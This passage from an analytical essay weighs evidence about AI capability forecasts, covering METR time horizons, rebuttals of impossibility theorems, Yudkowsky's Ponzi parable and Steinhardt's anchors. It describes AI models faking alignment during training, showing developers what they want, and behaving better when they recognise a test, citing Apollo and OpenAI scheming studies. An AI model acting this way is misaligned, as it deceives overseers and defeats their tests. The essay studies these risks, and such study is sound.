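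If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T₅₀). Setting this to 0.8 gives T₈₀/T₅₀ = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

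Most models were already further from the prediction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that Ord reanalysed, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap then widened. METR's figures for GPT-5, quoted on a web forum in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

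| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

These ratios are imprecise. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate of the 50% horizon rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5. But if Opus 4.5 had failed at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, far more than 27 minutes.

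A constant rate therefore seems to overestimate success on short tasks and underestimate it on long ones. For a task of about 48 hours, ten times Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, it gives a 0.1% chance of success. METR instead fits the curve 1/(1 + (t/T₅₀)^β), which gives about 21% when β ≈ 0.58, the value that matches the two horizons for Opus 4.5. Both figures are extrapolations, because METR's tasks were not that long.

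### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), to METR's data. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1, rises during the task if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, with most around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

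This shortens the tasks that a model can do with high reliability. With κ = 0.6, a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 15 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes at a constant rate. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

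Ord pointed out in 2025 that an agent's success rate can fall slowly as tasks get longer even if its errors multiply and it never recovers from them, because some tasks suit it much better than others. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on each task, with a half-life of ten hours on half the tasks and six minutes on the other half. On one-hour tasks it succeeds 93% of the time with the first kind and 0.1% with the second, an average of about 47%. On two-hour tasks the average is still about 44%. METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

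In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a curve of success rate against task length cannot separate these explanations, and proposes running each task twice. If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout each task, it is as likely to succeed in both runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task. In the example above, both probabilities are about 44%. Two successes on the one-hour task are more likely than one on the two-hour task if the failure rate rises during a task, and less likely if it falls.

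Zhao applied the method to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in the older data, the results suggested a rising rate, as one would expect from the compounding argument. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed on real people. The method also assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. If long tasks are also harder in ways that human time does not capture, the rate could seem to rise for that reason.

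Some evidence suggests that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems barely increases between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then increases steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Experiments that lengthen a single task avoid this problem. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, errors became more frequent as the task went on, except in reasoning models.

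Even if errors do multiply, the formula leaves out how fast e can fall. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps at which success is an even chance. METR put GPT-4's horizon, in 2023, at about 4 minutes. By May 2026 the strongest models had reached about 16 hours, beyond which METR considered its tasks unreliable. On Ord's original model, that is a 240-fold reduction in the failure rate in three years, without the redesign that LeCun thought necessary. (Some would count training models to reason at length as a redesign, but these models still write one token after another.)

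In November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it includes much longer tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that progress on real work inside OpenAI has been far slower than forecasts based on METR's chart. These are better reasons than the formula to doubt long-running agents, because an agent must notice an error to repair it, and errors are hardest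 to notice where no automatic check exists.

### A theorem about learning human behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, claims to prove that machine learning cannot produce human-like intelligence in any realistic amount of time. The paper imagines an engineer who works under ideal conditions and can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. She needs a learning method that turns these examples into a program of limited length, and the program only has to choose suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance.

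The proof relies on a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. Given a source of examples, the task is to tell whether some short program accounts for them perfectly or no short program does better than chance. The engineer could solve this problem by running her method and checking whether the resulting program beats chance on new examples. If her method were fast, it would give fast solutions to every problem in a huge class known as NP, which most experts believe is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems of the near future can be at best "decoys".

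The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no fast method can succeed with *every* source of examples, including sources constructed to be hard. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it is highly structured. Real learning systems also have *inductive biases*, meaning they find some patterns more easily than others, and these biases may suit human behaviour. To repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" precisely and then show that human behaviour is hard to learn for the systems people build.

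For example, no one knows a fast method that solves every Sudoku on grids of any size, and most experts think none exists, yet a computer solves newspaper Sudokus almost instantly.

The theorem also concerns a very low standard of performance. Language models already reply to people far more sensibly than chance would allow, and a naive reading of the theorem would rule this out too. Its defenders can answer that it concerns how the resources needed for learning grow as situations become more complicated, so success on a limited range of situations does not refute it. That is correct, but the theorem does not specify the point at which learning would need too many resources, and it gives no reason to expect that point to lie below human ability.

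### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that a language model performs about N² × d operations to process N tokens, where d is the number of values it uses to represent each token, regardless of what the prompt asks. One small model they measured performs about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt. Some tasks require more operations than the model performs, and they argue that it cannot complete these. They state a theorem that a model given a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N, "will unavoidably hallucinate".

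It is true that a fixed number of operations cannot complete a task that needs more. But by their own count, the theorem does not follow. Since n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N² × d only if n is greater than d, which is about 3,000 even in that small model. Their example of multiplying two matrices, which are square tables of numbers, is worse for them. Two tables with n rows and n columns contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 2n² tokens. The model then performs at least 4n⁴ × d operations, far more than the n³ multiplications in the usual method. (This doesn't prove that the model multiplies correctly, only that its number of operations is no obstacle.)

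A model makes a new pass for every token it writes and can use what it has already written as scratch paper, so the main bridging premise, that it has only one pass in which to find the answer, is false. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, studies idealised versions of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Without intermediate steps, these can solve only a narrow class of problems. If the number of steps may grow as a fixed power of the length of the input, they can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited in the same way, including matrix multiplication. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, so applying it to a trained model also requires a bridging premise.

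Sikka and Sikka give two reasons why they don't expect reasoning models to escape the limit. The first is that each basic operation is as limited as before. This is a weak reason, because each instruction in an ordinary computer is also very limited, and computers achieve a lot by carrying out many of them. The second, which is a real restriction, is that companies allow far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. At ten tokens per multiplication, writing out the product of two 10 × 10 tables takes about 10,000 tokens, and two 100 × 100 tables take about 10 million. But a model with access to a computer can write a three-line program instead. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems and groups of models can do more than one model alone.

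They also argue that an AI agent cannot check another agent's work on such tasks, because checking is often at least as hard as the task. Their example is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a number of cities. For 20 cities, comparing a proposed route with every alternative requires examining about 10¹⁷ routes. They rule out shortcuts for the checker, but a standard method from the 1960s finds the shortest route through n cities exactly in about n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities that is roughly 420 million steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds.

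Checking a matrix product is easier than computing one. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds suggested checking a claimed product AB = C by choosing a random column x of zeros and ones and comparing A(Bx) with Cx. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 checks take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes a billion.

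Sikka and Sikka count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task properly. Under this definition, a model could score 100% and still "hallucinate" every time, so no test score could count against the theorem. But then the theorem is no reason for a hospital or a bank to expect wrong answers.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Saba (2022), in a review, called Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out its structure, which in shortened form is:

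1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. No mathematical model can predict a complex system in this way.
4. So no one can engineer human-level intelligence.

Rapaport finds two claims in the third premise. The first, which he calls the "Epistemic Cannot", is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems. The second, the "Logical Cannot", is that no such method is possible. The conclusion needs the second claim, but most of the evidence supports only the first. Landgrebe and Smith examine existing methods and research projects and find that complex systems do not fit "any known type" of model. They compare their result to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually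 stop. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing comparable.

They expect no new method because, as Smith told the University at Buffalo for *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), it would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. They also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. So expert pessimism doesn't prove that a breakthrough is impossible, although it is a fair reason not to expect one soon.

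The second premise seems weaker to me. Rapaport distinguishes *emulating* a person (doing something in the same way) from *simulating* one (getting the same results by any method). AI needs only results within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith object that even an approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". Weather models do deviate this way, so we cannot use them to predict whether it will rain on a particular day two months from now, but they still produce realistic weather. Similarly, a program that holds a conversation has to reply sensibly, but it does not have to predict what a particular person would have said.

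Landgrebe and Smith add that an AI system would have to cope with a complex world as well as imitate a complex brain. Rapaport replies that people cope with the same world using very incomplete models of it, so its complexity alone should not stop a machine.

Their argument is much stronger against promises of perfection. They say that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide, and that no one can achieve it where complex systems are involved. They are probably right that nobody can prove a car safe in open traffic. Rapaport answers that human drivers cannot meet this standard either, and that what matters is whether the cars cause fewer serious accidents.

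### When the arguments hold

Some impossibility arguments apply to real systems with almost no further assumptions. Suppose a company claims that its program can shorten any computer file and later restore the original exactly. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have the same short version, and the program could not tell which to restore. Because this is true of every possible program, an investor can reject the claim without a test, and should not change her mind if the program shortens 1,000 files in a demonstration.

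This argument succeeds because the company promised something *without exception*. Fred Cohen used an argument of this kind in the 1980s to show that no virus detector can be perfect. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector would be wrong either way. Antivirus software is still useful because it doesn't need to be right about every possible program.

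Several theorems about language models use similar reasoning to show that any model must give false answers to infinitely many questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that such results need careful discussion before anyone applies them in practice. Users may rarely ask any of these questions, even though there are infinitely many. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many, but hardly any user would notice. The theorems refute a company's promise of a model with no false answers, but they do not explain the mistakes that users see today.

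Arguments about the *worst case* also matter when someone is looking for it. A type of input that makes up one in a billion random inputs may make up most of what a system receives once an attacker has found it. High measured accuracy on ordinary cases then gives little assurance, because the attacker does not choose cases at random. However, a proof that bad inputs exist doesn't show how hard they are to find, a question that cryptographers, for example, spend much of their effort on.

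*Fixed resources* can also impose a firm limit. The sorting program that only counts words cannot distinguish two letters with the same words in a different order, and a model limited to 64,000 tokens of output cannot list the moves for 15 disks. These conclusions are certain as long as the restriction stays in place. Anyone who relies on them should ask who controls the restriction, since a company may be able to remove it in the next update.

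### Why a list of failures is misleading

People tell the stories of perceptrons and the box in the pen because a machine later did what the argument seemed to forbid. When an argument is right, as with the one that no program can shorten every file, there is no later success to write about. These two stories therefore don't show that arguments of this kind always fail.

Suppose researchers have made 100 impossibility arguments, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong. As technology improves, engineers refute the 30. A historian who collects refuted arguments will find that all 30 were wrong, and would have found the same pattern if 95 of the 100 had been wrong. Her list therefore cannot show how often such arguments fail. To estimate that, she would have to collect every claim of impossibility from, say, the AI journals of the 1960s, before looking at what became of them. Even then, some claims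 would remain undecided, because a machine may still refute them. (A later section considers how to put a number on the chance that an argument is flawed.)

The refuted arguments are more useful for showing where such arguments go wrong. Bar-Hillel considered only programs that people supply with facts, while Sikka and Sikka treated a model as if it had only a single pass. Both conclusions covered more systems than the reasoning did, and a reader could have noticed this before better systems were built.

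Sceptics have their own list of failed forecasts. In 1965, for example, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The sceptics' list has the same fault, because it leaves out the forecasts that came true.

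## Whether a past record holds under new conditions

Bar-Hillel reasoned soundly about programs written by hand but wrongly extended his conclusion to every imaginable program. People who rely on test results can make the same mistake, because they collect results under one set of conditions and usually want to know about another. The hospital has counted the program's successes on last year's letters, but the staff need to know how it will handle next winter's.

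Engineers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the cases in a test and the cases a system meets in use. A change in the mix of cases is the easiest kind to handle. The program sorts 95% of typed letters correctly and 65% of handwritten ones, and one archived letter in ten is handwritten. If three in ten are handwritten next winter, the hospital should expect accuracy of 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 65 = 86%. This assumes only that the program sorts each kind of letter as accurately as before.

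Accuracy is harder to predict when a new kind of letter arrives. Suppose 20% of next winter's letters come through a telephone app, and the program's accuracy on the others stays at 92%. If its accuracy on app letters is a%, its overall accuracy is (0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × a)%, which could be anywhere from 73.6% to 93.6%. Testing more archived letters won't narrow that range. The right answer can also change while the letters look the same. Nurses may label a letter about a cough and a fever routine in an ordinary year and urgent during an outbreak.

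### A fraud with a perfect record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), attacks careless extrapolation with an invented dialogue. A spokesperson for "Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated" says that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144% of their money two years later, a return of 20% a year. The spokesperson calls it a purely empirical prediction that the next investors will get the same, and dismisses any doubt as theory. An epistemologist replies that nobody has observed the next investors' returns or the link between the old returns and the new ones, so someone has to argue for that link.

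Two accounts of Bankman fit the record. He may invest well and pay people honestly, or he may be running a Ponzi scheme, in which the organiser pays earlier investors with money from later ones. A fraudster has good reason to pay early investors, because their success attracts more money, so the payments cannot show which account is true. The record also covers only the investors who withdrew their money, not those who left it in.

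The two accounts differ about the future. If Bankman invests nothing and everyone withdraws after two years, each new group has to put in 1.44 times as much as the group before. A scheme that starts with $1 million needs about $38 million from the group that joins 20 years later, and about $1.5 billion from the group 20 years after that. It will eventually collapse, but nobody can work out the date from this theory. The spokesperson therefore calls the theory unfalsifiable. The epistemologist gives the example of two people who disagree about a coin. One says it always lands heads, and the other thinks it is fair. A single toss can refute only the first, but that is no reason to believe that coins always land heads.

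Laplace's *rule of succession* can make Bankman's record look even better. Under this rule, the probability of another success after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 99.9% for 1,000 repaid investors. The rule treats the investors as independent trials of one unchanging process. But when a Ponzi scheme collapses, all the remaining investors lose their money together, so 1,000 repaid investors are closer to one observation than to 1,000.

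Yudkowsky thinks people have to decide the matter using wider knowledge, such as the facts that earning 20% every year is extremely hard and that frauds of this kind are common enough. A scientist in the dialogue suggests avoiding theory by extending each observation only to similar circumstances. The epistemologist answers that people need a theory to tell which circumstances are similar. Although a later date is a real difference, we would not listen to someone who said that measurements of the electron's mass made before 2025 tell us nothing about later years.

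Yudkowsky concedes that simply extending a past record is right in some cases. If the electron's mass has measured the same for a century, the wisest prediction is that it will measure the same next year, since electrons have no known parts and nothing else we know gives a reason to expect a change. He also accepts that all our other knowledge rests on steps like this.

His real target is the inference that advanced AI systems will treat people well because today's models mostly do. He sketches five stages, which he admits are oversimplified:

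1. Models are too weak to think seriously about harming humanity.
2. Some talk wildly about doing so, and companies train them to stop.
3. Models have more coherent goals, but training can still change these or keep the models from voicing them.
4. Models know what their developers want to see, and show them that.
5. Models expect to win if they act against people, and do so.

On this account, models would seem mostly well behaved until the last stage, so their good behaviour could not rule that stage out. The parable supports this limited conclusion well, but it does not show that the stages are likely. People distrust Bankman because they know about real Ponzi schemes and how hard it is to earn such returns. Nobody has seen an AI system go through all five stages, and experts disagree about whether one would.

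### Is anyone making this argument?

A reader who later reviewed the essay had looked for people who argue like the spokesperson and found none. An AI model's first suggestion was a 2015 remark by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng allowed in that remark that the danger may come later. Another reader pointed to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a November 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues, and to people who end discussions by calling a risk "hypothetical".

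The first reader found a different argument in that essay. Barnett and colleagues consider the theory that AI systems have alien drives, which only happen to make them helpful in ordinary conditions. They argue that if this were true, AI misbehaviour would mostly look alien, but it mostly looks human. A critic could object that a system trying to persuade people would use human language whatever its drives, or that some of the misbehaviour is very strange. Both Barnett and colleagues and such a critic would be comparing a theory with evidence, which the spokesperson refuses to do.

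Other critics complain that Yudkowsky has invented a foolish empiricist. They say a sensible one would look beyond Bankman's own figures, see that his returns are far above normal, check what happened to earlier offers of this kind, and keep her money. This is good advice, and it requires no theory of Bankman's mind. But she faces the generality problem again, because she has to decide that "offers that seem too good to be true" is a better comparison than "earlier investments with Bankman", and she can't settle that from the payment records.

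A more general defence of empiricism in AI safety draws on the philosopher David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what only from experience. If he was right, nobody can work out by reasoning alone how a superintelligent machine would behave. Defenders of this view want people to be less certain and to do more experiments. They often cite Anthropic, which takes the dangers seriously but has written that even near-future systems are very difficult to predict.

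Hume also argued that no reasoning can prove that the future will resemble the past, which makes him hard to cite in support of relying on the record alone. If people should be less certain about AI, that applies equally to those who put the risk of catastrophe near zero and those who put it near one.

Hume's practical warning in *Of Commerce* is more useful. He wrote that a man making plans should never "draw his arguments too fine" or connect too long a chain of consequences.

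If each of an argument's ten steps has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 35% chance of being right (0.9¹⁰). A bricklayer who makes a mistake in the third row soon sees the wall lean, but someone reasoning about machines that don't exist yet may rest seven more steps on a mistaken third step without noticing. Even surgeons, who had patients to observe, kept performing radical mastectomies for decades based on a false theory.

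The multiplication can also mislead, because steps may support one another, a conclusion may follow by more than one route, and a single step in a short argument may contain several hidden assumptions, as the spokesperson's does. Still, the calculation is a good reason to prefer arguments that yield predictions people can check along the way.

### Steinhardt's middle position

*More Is Different for AI* (2022) introduces a series of posts by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt on two ways of thinking about AI risk, which he calls Engineering (starting from experiments on existing systems) and Philosophy (reasoning about very advanced systems, often with thought experiments). He began mostly on the Engineering side. In a reply to a reader of another post in the series, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he guessed that machine learning researchers rely 95% on empiricism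 and 5% on philosophy, and recommended a split closer to half and half.

He shifted his view because new abilities can appear abruptly as developers make systems larger. One of his examples is arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The largest version could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but the next largest did so only about half the time, and much smaller versions could hardly do it at all. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the improvement.

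Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo later argued, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), that the scoring rule often creates such jumps. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all five digits are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its accuracy on whole answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The jump is easier to predict for a researcher who knows to track single digits, but a user who needs correct sums will still notice a sudden change.

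Steinhardt thinks empirical findings generalize surprisingly far, even to systems with new abilities. For example, researchers have known since 2013 about *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that make a neural network give a wrong answer. As far as he knew in 2022, every neural network had this weakness, despite large changes in how people built and trained them. He also expects a network that is good at a task to behave fairly sensibly in unfamiliar situations if its training examples were varied enough. A network trained only on pictures from America might ignore the words on a French street sign, or mistake the sign for a similar American one, but it would rarely do something random.

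Steinhardt gives the example of a group of researchers who, in the mid-20th century, studied viruses that attack bacteria, although some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could teach them much about complex organisms. The group's work led to discoveries about genes that also hold for humans. Steinhardt argues that findings carry over when the same mechanism produces them in both cases, and that people often recognise the mechanism only afterwards.

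One reader objected that these biologists already knew a lot about humans, and so knew what to look for. An alien who had studied only bacteria might conclude that the intelligent creatures on Earth reproduce by splitting in two. The objection is strong when nobody has seen the new system, but weaker when the system is next year's version of a familiar one, which researchers can soon test.

In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) recommends thought experiments as a further guide when future systems will differ in kind from past ones. In one such experiment, a system always chooses the best means to its goal, which differs from the goal its developers intended. It knows that they will change its goal if they find out, so it behaves as they wish during training. Tests on systems too weak to plan in this way would probably not suggest this possibility. The thought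 experiment raises it but does not show that real training produces such systems.

*Anchor Weights for ML*, also by Steinhardt, assigns numerical weights to the compromise. He gives current machine-learning systems a weight of 4 (about 37% of the total), complex systems in general 3 (about 28%), thought experiments 2 (about 19%), and six narrower comparisons, such as evolution and the economy, a combined 1.7 (about 16%). He thinks one could reasonably weight thought experiments twice as heavily as current systems, or the reverse, but not five times as heavily.

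A reader replied that weights are hard to assign without a specific question, since future systems may resemble humans in some ways and not in others. Steinhardt agrees that the weights should vary with the question. The weights are more useful as a warning against relying on one kind of evidence than as a method of calculation. For the hospital's letters, a thought experiment about ideal planners should get a weight of about zero.

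### Powered flight

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Felin and Holweg favour theory more strongly. They argue that people make discoveries by holding beliefs that the available data do not yet support, a mismatch they call *data-belief asymmetry*. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight.

In the late 19th century, the record suggested that flying machines would not work. In 1888 the geologist Joseph LeConte argued that no flying animal weighs more than about 50 pounds, and that a machine carrying an engine, fuel and a pilot would be far too heavy to fly. Wilbur and Orville Wright treated flight as a set of separate problems, including lift, power and control. When their 1901 glider produced less lift than they had calculated from published tables, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small model wings. They made their first powered flights in December 1903.

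LeConte may have been right about animals, but their limits need not apply to a machine with fixed wings and a petrol engine. A causal theory could show why the record might not carry over. The Wrights also used it to decide what to measure, so they had some data to work from even though no successful flight had yet shown that such a machine could work.

Believing something without supporting data is no sign of being right, though. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines, who are less well known, did the same. Unlike them, the Wrights could test parts of their theory cheaply before risking their lives on the whole.

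Felin and Holweg also conclude that AI is largely backward-looking and imitative, because it predicts from past data, whereas people can run experiments to get new data. This description is less accurate for a model that writes a program, runs it and corrects it after seeing the result than for one that only continues text. Running the program gives the model new data too, although the model's developers usually choose the task.

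### Systems that can tell they are being tested

Some systems behave differently during a test, unlike a wing, which produces the same lift whether or not anyone is measuring it. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for an AI model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, m its rate of misbehaviour when it takes a situation to be real, and m₀ its rate when it takes the situation to be a test. Testers will then observe a rate of

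(1 − a)m + am₀.

If a model recognises 90% of tests, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, testers will observe misbehaviour in 0.5% of tests. Users will experience it in 5% of real uses, if the model never mistakes real use for a test. Running ten times as many tests only makes the estimate of 0.5% more precise. The bound of 3/n on the failure rate after n trials without a failure has the same limitation, because it applies only to the conditions of the trials.

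In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, the rate was 58%, up from 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 also deceived less often, but Apollo could not tell whether the model was better behaved or just better at recognising tests. In February 2026, Apollo found so much evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 that it gave no formal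 assessment of the model.

These rates depend heavily on the tests, as the difference between 13% and 58% shows. They may understate awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They also don't show by themselves that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions. Its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use, though the study does not show how much.

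Evaluation awareness weakens claims about what a model *will not* do more than claims about what it *can* do. A model that recognises a test may fail because it is holding back, whereas a success still shows that it can do the task. The hospital's program only counts words and cannot recognise a test, so the hospital needs to consider this problem only for the app.

### Extending a trend

People also predict what AI systems that don't exist yet will be able to do by extending the trend in past test scores. They can instead argue from causes, such as a new training method or a shortage of computer chips. Most forecasts combine the two.

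LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming contest problems. When researchers introduced it in June 2025, no model they tested solved any of the hard ones. The median expert in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute later predicted that the best 2026 score on the hard problems would be 14%. GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on one set of hard problems.

Extending the first result would have given a prediction of 0%. The experts had reasons to expect progress and came closer, but GPT-5.2's score of 33% was still more than twice what they predicted. The score comes from a single set of hard problems, and such sets can be small. If this one had contained 15 problems, 33% would mean five solved, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 58%. Even then, the experts' prediction would have been at the bottom of that range.

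A longer series makes extrapolation easier, but the forecaster still has to choose where the trend begins. METR's paper of March 2025 found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend for 15 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes gives 2^(15/7) × 59 minutes, or a little over four hours, for May 2026. The strongest models had reached about 16 hours by then. Someone who had used only the most recent models, whose horizons seemed to double about every four months, would have predicted roughly 13 hours. (METR had changed some of its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.)

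The shorter period gave the better forecast here, but it contained fewer models, so a few lucky results could have produced the faster trend. In 2025, a forecaster choosing between the periods needed a reason to think something had changed, such as the new practice of training models to reason at length.

Simon's 1965 prediction was far too optimistic, so experts do not always underestimate AI. A fair comparison would score every forecast in a survey against a trend fixed in advance. Until someone makes that comparison, forecasters can treat a trend as Meehl treated a formula, and depart from it only for a reason they can name, such as a shortage of chips.

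### When a record carries over

The hospital can start by checking how similar the new cases are to the old ones. Yudkowsky suggests predicting from past cases only when there is one defensible set of cases to compare with, and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another. Last year's monthly accuracy figures show how much variation to expect. The hospital can also mix archived letters with new ones, cover the dates, and see whether anyone can tell them apart. If people can easily tell them apart because the app letters are shorter, someone should test the program on short letters.

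A program can fail on cases similar to those it was tested on if the cause of its earlier success is gone. If next winter's letters matched the archive word for word but lacked the clerks' red stamp, a program that relied on the stamp would fail. The pneumonia model's prediction for asthmatics would also fail if a hospital stopped sending them to intensive care. Knowing the mechanism can also justify a prediction about cases that look very different, as with the viruses and human genes. When a supplier updates its program, the hospital should ask whether the new version still works in the same way before relying on the earlier 92% figure.

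The record is least reliable when somebody gains by behaving well for a while and badly later. Shakespeare's King Lear judged his daughters by how they spoke to him while he still had a kingdom to give away, and two of them treated him badly once they had it. Bankman could repay small sums for years because he hoped for larger ones. The hospital's program has no such motive, but its supplier may have one, and could give a trial more attention than it will give ordinary service. Whoever examines a record should therefore ask who knew about the test and what they could gain by acting differently once more money or power was at stake.

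When only the cases have changed, a small new record can be better evidence than a large old one. The hospital could run the program on the first 300 app letters while nurses continue to sort them by hand. If the program sorted 276 correctly, its accuracy would again be 92%, with an interval from about 89% to 95%. Such a trial would not have exposed Bankman, because he would willingly have repaid 300 small investors, but an auditor with access to his accounts could have exposed him.

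## Weighing an argument against a measurement in one calculation

When an argument and a test score conflict, people don't have to accept one and discard the other. They can treat both as evidence and combine them with *Bayes's rule*, a theorem of probability named after the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. For a claim X and new evidence E, the rule is

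P(X | E) / P(¬X | E) = [P(X) / P(¬X)] × [P(E | X) / P(E | ¬X)],

where ¬X means that X is false and the upright bar means "given". The odds after seeing the evidence are the *prior odds*, from before it, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if X is true than if X is false.

Suppose 1 letter in 100 to the hospital describes a heart attack, and the words "crushing pain" appear in 30% of those letters and 1% of the others. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 30, so the odds for a letter with these words are 30 to 99, a probability of about 23%. The words are strong evidence, but heart attacks are rare enough that most letters containing them are about something else.

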